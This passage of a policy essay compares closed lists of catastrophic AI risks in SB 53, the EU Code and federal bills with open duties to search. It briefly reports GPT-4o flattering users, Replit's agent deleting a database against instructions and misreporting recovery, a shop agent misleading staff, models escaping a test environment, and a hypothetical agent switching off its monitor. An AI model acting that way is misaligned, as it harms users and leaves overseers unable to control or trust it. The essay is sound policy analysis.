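OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's standard checks. They included tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality; hands-on sessions with experienced staff; and trials with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

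OpenAI didn't test the update for sycophancy before release, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the release process didn't yet include their work. The formal tests of the update generally looked good and the trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update.

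The release began on 24 April. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some volunteers try updates early. It kept at least the first promise. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

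A company can evidently extend its own list within months of a public embarrassment. But the case also weakens the idea that naming a hazard is enough. OpenAI had named sycophancy in its principles but had no test for it, so naming it did little. The testers had something close to an open duty, since their job was to notice anything wrong, and they partly succeeded. But OpenAI had no rule requiring it to investigate their unease before releasing the update.

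### Six incidents, sorted

SB 53's list and the Code's two tracks would treat real incidents quite differently. None of the six incidents in this table killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property, so the SB 53 column shows whether the model's conduct would be on the list if the harm were large enough.

| Incident | SB 53's list | The Code's four specified risks | The Code's open track |
|---|---|---|---|
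| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | No | Probably not | Yes, as a risk to mental health |
| Anthropic's shop agent loses money and misleads staff, 2025 | No | No | Unlikely, because the harm is so small |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Arguable | Arguable, as loss of control | Possible |
| Hackers run a spying campaign through Claude, September 2025 | Doubtful | Yes, cyber offence | Not needed |
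| Grok makes sexualised images of real people, from December 2025 | No | No | Yes, the Code gives it as an example |
| OpenAI's models escape a test environment, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, loss of control | Not needed |

The spying campaign is the clearest success for naming risks in advance. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with humans making only a handful of important decisions in each attack. The Code had named cyber offence two months before Anthropic detected the campaign, and large developers had worried about it for years, which is probably why Anthropic had staff looking for this kind of misuse. SB 53's item on cyberattacks fits the campaign less well than the Code's does, because the hackers could argue that the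 few decisions humans made amounted to meaningful human oversight, which is not an issue under the Code.

Replit's agent deleted a customer's database of business contacts despite instructions not to change anything. It then sent the customer messages that wrongly said he couldn't recover the data. Ignoring an instruction looks like evading the user's control, which is on SB 53's list of risks. But the customer could still switch the agent off, so a developer might call the incident an ordinary malfunction.

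Not every surprising failure belongs in a law on severe risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person, and tried to contact the company's security team when told that it was a computer program. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessor might learn from these trials how easily people can manipulate an agent, but the harm was far from systemic.

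Grok's images are the most serious harm missing from both lists. Users of X asked the model to undress people in photographs, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's definition excludes this harm, however many people it affects, because the law focuses on catastrophes more than on immediate harms such as bias or loss of privacy, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) points out. Other laws cover such images. The Code leaves the harm to the open track.

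These six incidents were chosen to vary, so the number of yeses isn't a success rate. Among them, the named risks cover deliberate attacks and escapes fairly well, and the clear misses are harms to users and bystanders from ordinary, popular products.

### Did an open duty find any of these hazards first?

Supporters of closed lists can reply that an open duty does not make people better at foreseeing risks. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the insecticide DDT, which came into wide use before scientists had considered its side effects. A general duty to assess foreseeable risks would have done little to prevent this.

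There is no public evidence that an open duty led a developer to identify a hazard before it caused trouble in any of the six incidents. Users, customers or the company's own monitoring found most of the hazards afterwards. Anthropic's shop experiment revealed odd behaviour before anyone depended on the agent, but Anthropic ran the experiment voluntarily.

The evidence against open duties is weaker than it looks, though. Article 55 did not apply until August 2025, after the GPT-4o update, the first shop trial and the deleted database. Successes are also hard to observe, because if a developer finds a hazard during its search and fixes it before release, no incident follows and the public probably never sees the Model Report. Successes under a list are just as hard to observe.

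Grok is the hardest case for supporters of open duties because the hazard was already known. In March 2025, a joint letter published by CDT (2025) quoted an international scientific report that called intimate images made without consent an "already well established" harm of general-purpose AI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed the Code's safety chapter that summer, and X also had an open duty under the Digital Services Act. The image tool may have used a model too small for the systemic-risk duties to apply, or xAI may have considered the danger and judged it acceptable or not systemic. Either way, an open duty and a published example didn't stop the release, and the Commission had no power to enforce Article 55 at the time.

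Legislators wrote the AI Act before AI agents were common, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it rests on a tacit assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release. They also think agents widen the knowledge gaps between the developer of a model, the company that builds a product on it and the customer who uses that product. In the Replit case, the customer found out about the deleted database first, Replit found out next, and the developer of the underlying model found out later, if at all. A general duty on that developer to identify risks works only if it learns of such incidents.

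The AI Office is best placed to find out whether open duties work, because it can check whether any Model Report described a hazard before the first incident and whether the developer did anything about it.

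## Why named lists are hard to change

A legislature that finds a gap in its list can add an item, but this is becoming harder for California's definition of "catastrophic risk" because other legislatures have copied it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois definition, as given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, follows California's almost word for word. On 23 July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill in Congress with most of the same text. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls SB 53 a template for federal and international approaches.

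According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definition in the sponsors' first version, a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, didn't require the harm to arise from a single incident. Many small thefts by one AI agent could have met that draft's financial threshold without any argument about whether they were one incident. The July bill restored California's single-incident requirement. It isn't clear whether the sponsors did this to match the states. They were willing to change the definition in other ways, since the same bill added cyber weapons to the list.

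Companies benefit from a common definition because they can use one safety framework and one set of assessments in every state. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for the Illinois law to start by listing what they have already written for California and New York. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more generally that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

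The same benefit makes any one text harder to change. Suppose Illinois added harmful manipulation to its list. Large developers would have to design and run new tests for a single state, and their lobbyists could accuse Illinois of breaking a shared standard. Developers might also lose the option of complying with the Illinois law by following a federal regime. Illinois will allow this only if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a federal law based on California's three items could fall short of a longer Illinois list.

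States could replace a definition that spread in ten months just as quickly if a large state went first. The main obstacle is that the first state to act would face complaints while the others waited to see what happened.

### What federal pre-emption would fix in place

A federal law that overrides state laws would prevent states from acting before Congress does. The June draft limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's limits on state law have no expiry date, so only Congress could then change the list for the whole country.

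Supporters see this as the point of the bill. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill was still in a U.S. House committee in September and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

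Most of the bill's pre-emption applies only to catastrophic risks. A state could probably still require developers to report on emotional dependence, which the bill's definition doesn't cover. But a state that assessed the listed risks more broadly, for example by dropping the single-incident requirement, would be legislating on a subject that the bill reserves for the federal government. It is less clear whether a state could require disclosures about automated AI research, since a developer could argue that any such disclosure relates to loss of control.

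The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let officials update parts of the law, but not its list of risks. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, which could reduce the number of companies the law covers, but could not lower them.

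### The definition that California's review leaves out

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The term "catastrophic risk" doesn't appear in this section of the law, as AGORA reproduces it.

It makes sense to review the size thresholds often. As methods improve, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model, so a fixed number dates quickly. The review criteria also suit numerical thresholds better than lists of dangers. The department has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In its findings, the legislature warned that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic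 risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again, but it gave no similar warning about new kinds of risk.

No official has a duty to review each year whether the list's three kinds of model conduct are still the right ones, though the department could still raise the subject and legislators can amend any definition. The list also limits the state's own evidence, so that evidence will rarely show legislators that the list is too short. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A hundred deaths from bad medical advice would not appear in the summary, because they fit none of the Act's four kinds of incident.

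SB 53 repeats its definition of "catastrophic risk" in the Labor Code for whistleblowers, so an amendment would have to change both versions. If legislators added a new risk only to the first, a company would have to assess that risk, but the Act might not protect an employee who disclosed it.

Other laws and drafts have included broader reviews. Starting in 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency must publish a yearly report recommending updates to the Act, and Morrison Foerster's description does not limit these to the size thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June federal draft would have required yearly recommendations on key definitions starting in 2028. The summary of the July bill by Rep. Trahan's office mentions only "narrow" rulemaking authority and no such recommendations.

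### Tests, specialists and auditors

Even where the text is easy to amend, people who have built their work around the named risks may prefer to keep them. The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions under which an early choice tends to persist, and the political scientist Paul Pierson later applied them to public institutions. All four fit AI testing reasonably well. A biological uplift study is expensive to set up because it requires laboratories, volunteers and people who know which questions are too dangerous to ask. The second study is cheaper and better than the first. Results are more useful when other companies test for the same thing. Companies also hire for the risks they expect future laws to name, which makes it easier for the next legislature to name them.

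Government institutes have also kept the same risk domains through political change. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and dropped much of the language of safety, but it still told the centre to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The domains persisted partly through inertia and partly because they are the dangers that national security officials take most seriously.

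The FRONTIER Act would add a profession of licensed auditors. To obtain a licence, an auditing organisation would submit its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and panels of experts on specific catastrophic risks could advise the government on whether to grant it. An auditor would lose its licence if technological change made its methods obsolete. This is a good safeguard against outdated tests but not against an outdated list, because the auditor would check only the risks in the definition. An organisation that had hired virologists and security engineers would also have a commercial interest in keeping the risks those specialists assess on the list. That interest is a prediction, since no such auditors exist yet.

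These groups have much less reason to oppose additions. When a legislature adds a sixth or seventh risk, a virologist faces some competition for the budget but loses nothing else directly, and specialists in the new risk have strong reason to campaign for it. The tests are also less settled than the argument about inertia suggests. Khan's study for the Institute for Security and Technology found that even cyber and CBRN capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Institutional inertia should therefore protect existing items more than it blocks new ones.

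### Automated AI research as a test case

Automated AI research, in which models develop better models, shows how well the lists cover a worry that grew after legislators wrote them. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do by themselves, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found thresholds for automated AI research alongside those for biological weapons and cyberattacks. California's legislators still left it out of their list in 2025. By June 2026 the OpenAI blueprint that Khan examined reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, meaning that AI was already speeding up its own development.

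The only item in SB 53 that might cover it is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and whether that item applies depends on what goes wrong.

Suppose a research agent switches off the software that monitors it to finish an experiment sooner. It has evaded its developer's control. The developer would have to assess the risk if it could foresee that this might lead to harm on the scale the Act covers. Keeping the agent inside the company wouldn't avoid the duty, because SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight.

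The case is harder if an obedient agent designs a more capable successor at its developer's request, and the successor escapes a year later. The first model never evaded anybody. But the Act refers to a risk that the use of "a frontier model" will contribute to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model", and it doesn't require the two to be the same. A court could decide that using the first model for research materially contributed to the second model's escape. The developer would reply that nobody could have foreseen what a model that hadn't been designed yet would do.

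Suppose that no model disobeys. Thousands of agents run the company's research, progress that used to take two years takes three months, and the staff approve results they no longer have time to understand. The company could reach hazardous capabilities before it has safeguards for them. This danger is close to what people fear from recursive self-improvement, but SB 53's list doesn't include it, because the developer gave up control voluntarily and rapid progress isn't an incident. The duty to assess would begin only when a particular model might be able to do one of the listed things, which could be very late.

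The EU Code of Practice handles this better. Its definition of loss of control depends on whether humans can still reliably direct a model, and it gives models that autonomously create or improve other AI as one way humans can lose that ability. Staff who can no longer follow their own company's research may be losing that ability even if every model follows instructions. The Code also lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory would struggle to leave the subject out, though it could still argue that fast research under working controls isn't a loss of control. It would then have to consider the risk in its open search.

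In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California would still need to respond to the "novel challenges" of potential recursive self-improvement. They treat SB 53 as a first step and warn that California's choices now will shape how it manages risks for years. They also describe a dilemma, since acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed.

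Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in a policy newsletter, finds no specific legal limits on what companies may do with systems that result from self-improvement. It still opposes new standards for now because policymakers might not be able to design them well. This is a good argument against a fixed technical limit, but a much weaker one against adding automated research to SB 53's list, because the Act mainly requires disclosure.

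### Fifteen agents and seven experiments

US oversight of dangerous biological research has faced a similar problem over a longer period. In 2011 two research groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The following year the US government adopted a policy for research that could easily be misused. The policy listed 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and anthrax, and seven types of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A federally funded project needed special review only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed type of experiment.

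Critics objected that a scientist could do equally dangerous work on something that wasn't on the list. The list never included a coronavirus, even after SARS, MERS and COVID-19. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University described a hybrid that combined the Omicron spike protein with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected with it. The university pointed out that the early strain had killed 100%. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous the work was, but the 2012 policy didn't require anyone to review it.

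The government did have a broader test, a 2017 framework for research expected to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", a term it defined by description. The health department reviewed only a handful of projects under the framework, because funding officials had to identify candidates and refer them. Early in 2023 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended extending the 2012 policy to experiments with any pathogen if scientists could reasonably expect one of the seven effects.

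The government's new policy, published in May 2024, combined a much longer list of agents and nine types of experimental result with a second category for work that could reasonably be expected to turn any pathogen into a pandemic threat. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this research by seven outcomes and by its potential for significant societal consequences, without naming any agent. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis, which the 2024 list had expressly left out. The September deadline passed without a replacement policy.

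This history is good evidence that a list can stay the same for more than a decade after an important omission becomes obvious, even when officials can change it without a vote in Congress. It also shows that an open definition can be applied too rarely, as after 2017, or more widely than scientists expected, as in 2025. It doesn't show that the list caused any outbreak, or that a broader policy would have prevented one. The comparison with AI is also inexact. Pathogens have names and fairly clear boundaries, while a general model's capabilities overlap. The 2012 policy also relied on the government's power as a funder, which it doesn't have over AI companies.

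A different biological list changed quickly. The federal "select agent" rules control who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, and the law requires the government to review the list at least every two years. In November 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses through an interim rule that took effect immediately. A named list can therefore change quickly if an agency has the power to amend it and a duty to review it regularly. SB 53 gives no agency that power or that duty for catastrophic risk.

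### The case for a list that is hard to change

A debate about adding manipulation or automated research to a list would also give companies a chance to argue for taking something out. California's legislators added a duty to use outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The core list of risks survived in both states.

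The Senate talks of September 2026 show how a new list might be shorter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care for developers, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three leading the talks, wrote on social media that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. His post wasn't a legal definition, and the negotiators hadn't published a text. But a federal list with only those two risks would omit cyberattacks and loss of control, and the override could prevent states from restoring them.

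A stable list also makes results comparable over time. If a company must report on biological risk every year, readers can see whether the risk is growing, and the company can't quietly switch to a subject that makes it look better. Companies sometimes drop a risk from their own policies, which is easier when no law requires them to keep it.

These arguments support making items hard to remove but not hard to add, and a statute can treat the two differently. It could let an agency add a risk by regulation, after publishing its evidence and consulting the public, but let only the legislature remove one. Senator Cantwell's outline comes close to this, because the standards body could add to the named risks but not drop any. Companies could fairly object that such a list would only grow. One answer would be to let each addition expire after a few years unless the legislature confirmed it. The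 agency would then have time to respond to a new hazard, and legislators would decide what stays on the list permanently.

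## What developers do when the choice is theirs

California and the EU both require large developers to plan how they will manage severe risks, but let them decide much of what the plans contain. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name. A management-based rule for a meat plant, for example, requires the plant to work out where contamination could happen, decide how to prevent it and keep records. A technology-based rule would instead specify the plant's equipment, and a performance-based rule would limit the bacteria in its meat.

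They argue that this approach suits industries where a regulator can't easily measure results and can't prescribe one technology, because companies differ or their methods keep changing. Frontier AI fits this description well. No regulator can measure the probability of a pandemic that hasn't happened, and although the few developers work in similar ways, their methods change every few months. The developers also know far more about their models than any official.

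The US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to write such plans since the 1990s, but it also tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Meat plants therefore work under something like the EU's hybrid, in which the government checks for named bacteria and each plant has to find other hazards itself. Government auditors reported in 2002 that the department's inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge the plans.

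### When it pays not to look

Coglianese and Lazer treat a company as making two decisions: whether to look for problems, and whether to act on what it finds. In simplified form, the company looks when

*E* + *P* > *C*

where *E* is the payoff it expects from acting on its findings, *P* is the expected penalty for not looking (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it), and *C* is the cost of looking.

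In their example, a company has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million, so *E* is $100,000. It will look voluntarily if looking costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will force it to fix for $2 million, *E* falls to minus $100,000. Without a penalty, the company then won't look even if looking is free. A duty to fix any problems it finds can therefore stop a company from searching when it would have searched without any law.

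The sums are larger in AI. Suppose a search for unlisted hazards costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding one that delays a launch, at a cost of $100 million. The developer searches only if the expected penalty for not searching exceeds $11 million. If its annual revenue is $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, so the AI Office would have to detect about one in 55 skipped searches and impose the maximum fine each time. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if detection were certain, and SB 53 doesn't require a search beyond its list anyway. This hypothetical example leaves out lawsuits, reputation and the wish of many employees not to hurt anyone, all of which are reasons to search.

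One remedy is to require companies to look for risks but not to fix them. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but doesn't require them to carry out their plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This works when the fix also saves money, as using less solvent often does. A developer that finds its most popular model is making users dependent can't expect to save money by fixing it. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case, government has to enforce both the planning and the action. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that the results are unlikely to be reliable enough for this approach to be the main means of environmental protection.

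### Five company frameworks

The table compares one framework from each of five developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole EU Code of Practice, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

| Framework and date | Domains among the Code's four | Risk beyond the four | Stated way of finding new risks |
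|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI | Automated research in fields such as energy and robotics | Publishes its criteria for choosing risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber offence; AI self-improvement | None | Five criteria for tracking a risk, and a second list of risks to research |
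| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | All four | None | No defined process |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control | None | No defined process |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber offence | None | Criteria for listing an outcome, then scenarios for each listed outcome |

OpenAI's second list holds risks that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests. The list is useful because it lets a company study a hazard before it knows how to set a threshold.

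Anthropic is the most informative case because it keeps two documents, one voluntary and one written to comply with the law. The voluntary one, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", a much higher threshold than California's 50 deaths, and sets no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) called it odd that the company's August report on its models' risks left cyber out of the core threats. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice.

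Anthropic covers cyber offence in its other document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its December 2025 announcement of the framework listed cyber offence, CBRN, AI sabotage and loss of control. A description Anthropic updated in July 2026 adds harmful manipulation, which the Code requires but SB 53 doesn't. So the compliance document includes the risks that legislators and the Code's drafters named, while the voluntary policy omits two of them. This is fairly direct evidence that a named list changes what a company writes down, but not that it changes how much the company tests. Anthropic also studies cybersecurity, discrimination and election integrity outside both documents.

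The voluntary policy is shorter than California's list, but it covers a risk that the list omits. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted its list. The current version applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, so a statute that copied the March wording would have been out of date within weeks.

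The July revision also shows the risk of letting a company define its own threshold. Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without them. This is coherent, since the policy addresses runaway acceleration, but under this definition a developer could hand over much of its research to models without meeting the threshold.

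### Persuasion and manipulation in 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. The second version of the framework, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

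The new version also introduced the five criteria. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion probably fails on severity and speed, because a campaign that swings an election takes months and may kill nobody, although a stolen election might be very hard to remedy. This explanation is inferred from the criteria. It is odder that OpenAI left persuasion off its list of risks to research, since listing it there would have kept the subject in the framework without requiring a threshold.

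By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company said this built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google later reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which it released that November, had not reached the threshold.

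The timing of the two decisions makes it hard to call one company careless and the other careful. OpenAI made its decision three months before the Code was final, although the March draft already had manipulation on the compulsory list. Google made its decision two months after the final Code named the risk, when it had already signed, so it may have been complying as much as choosing. The practical difference has also narrowed, because OpenAI committed by signing the Code to assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office, whether or not its own framework tracks that risk. Outside the EU, OpenAI can still decide how much attention to give it.

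### Scoring the search for unknown risks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher first scored each framework on the criteria for identifying risks, and two others reviewed all the scores.

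| | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 version) | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% |

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new dangers, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 set out to discover new categories of risk. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, but would still find almost nothing to copy on unknown risks.

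The companies did little better at explaining their omissions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left a risk out. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't show how the excluded ones fail them. The Canadian company Cohere is more open. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, along with models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers the research immature and the threat models unclear, a argument critics can at least answer with a better study.

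These scores measure written promises, and a company may look for new hazards without promising to. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the practice wasn't in its framework. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests after the GPT-4o episode, also outside its framework. The method can also reward a commitment to a poor process, because it checks whether a process exists and not whether it works. The benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on the scoring. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write the framework that came third, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version they scored, so its figures are out of date.

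Developers' rankings depend on which documents a study counts. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this ranking, partly because Meta describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network on its own. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' methods with the Code's measures on identifying risks, building scenarios and open-ended testing. This is a fairer test of signatories than a comparison with nuclear power, because they have agreed to those measures. Meta refused to sign, so in its case the comparison shows how far its methods are from measures it did not agree to. The best evidence would be the number of real hazards each company found before its users did, but none of these studies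 includes that count, and the information is mostly confidential.

### METR's model framework

A developer that wants its framework to include a search for other risks can start from a free template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template describes a hypothetical developer that follows the Code's two tracks, assessing the four specified risks and searching for others. In the August 2025 version, examples of other risks to review include concentration of power, economic security and the welfare of animals. In November METR added material for SB 53 and made the timing more definite. The developer begins looking for risks when it starts pre-training, and normally repeats the full assessment of its most capable model on the market every six months.

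The August version contains one commitment that the Code doesn't expressly require. The developer publishes, in the document accompanying each model, the specific risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. If OpenAI had done this for persuasion, readers would know which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. Of the five companies, Anthropic comes closest to this, because its policy requires regular risk reports to state the criteria for choosing threats, and its February 2026 report has an appendix on them.

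Such reasons can be brief, as METR's own text shows. It leaves radiological weapons out of its example tier because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are very hard to obtain. An expert could quickly dispute either claim.

METR's template has detailed tiers for cyber offence, biological weapons and automated research, but for harmful manipulation it has only a note for the developer to define a measurable tier. This gives some support to companies that find manipulation hard to fit into a threshold system. METR warns that the template isn't state of the art, that its safeguards may be insufficient and that it might not fully comply with the Code. Even so, the template is more specific about the search for new risks than most of what companies have published.

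### Inconvenient risks

Critics of developer discretion argue that companies will leave out the risks that would burden them most. The strongest example in Stelling and colleagues' study is xAI. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The final framework, published the following month, had no such thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove a motive, but because xAI didn't have to justify the change, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was an honest change of method or a convenient one.

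One argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they see dangers first. Anthropic's early threshold for automated research and OpenAI's work on models that underperform in tests or undermine safeguards both support this, since legislators hadn't asked for either. A developer may also have good reasons to drop a risk category, because testing for a vague risk takes specialists away from studying a clearer one.

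Both arguments are partly right, and they seem to apply to different risks. The hazards companies have added voluntarily mostly concern what future models might do. Those they have left out or moved elsewhere, such as persuasion, are closer to the ordinary use of their current products. Stopping a future model from sabotaging research costs little revenue today, while making a popular chatbot less persuasive or less engaging might cost a lot. Google DeepMind's decision on manipulation is a counterexample, and five companies are too few to establish a pattern. But Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this pattern, which suggests that lawmakers should worry more about companies' discretion over the effects of current products than over speculative technical risks.

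Outside evaluators narrow the gap for risks that a company has already chosen. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. A company seems unlikely to reach that verdict about itself in public. But the section METR reviewed covered a listed risk. In its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", but doesn't expressly ask them to look for missing ones. The policy requires external review only when a report covers models above the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can request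 a review at other times, but thezvi reported that it hadn't done so for the August report.

Published reasoning is better suited to finding omissions, because anyone can read it and a virologist or a child psychologist may notice what an AI specialist missed. It is also inexpensive. But companies do not have to answer their critics, and a company can publish a poor reason every year without consequences.

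The AI Office could require every signatory to say which risks it considered and rejected, and why. The Code already requires signatories to keep records of key decisions, so a company with a serious process for identifying risks could answer quickly, while a company without one would have to admit that or invent one. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, this requirement would raise the expected penalty for not looking for risks, because it would make that failure much easier to detect. The Office wouldn't need to know in advance what a search would have found.
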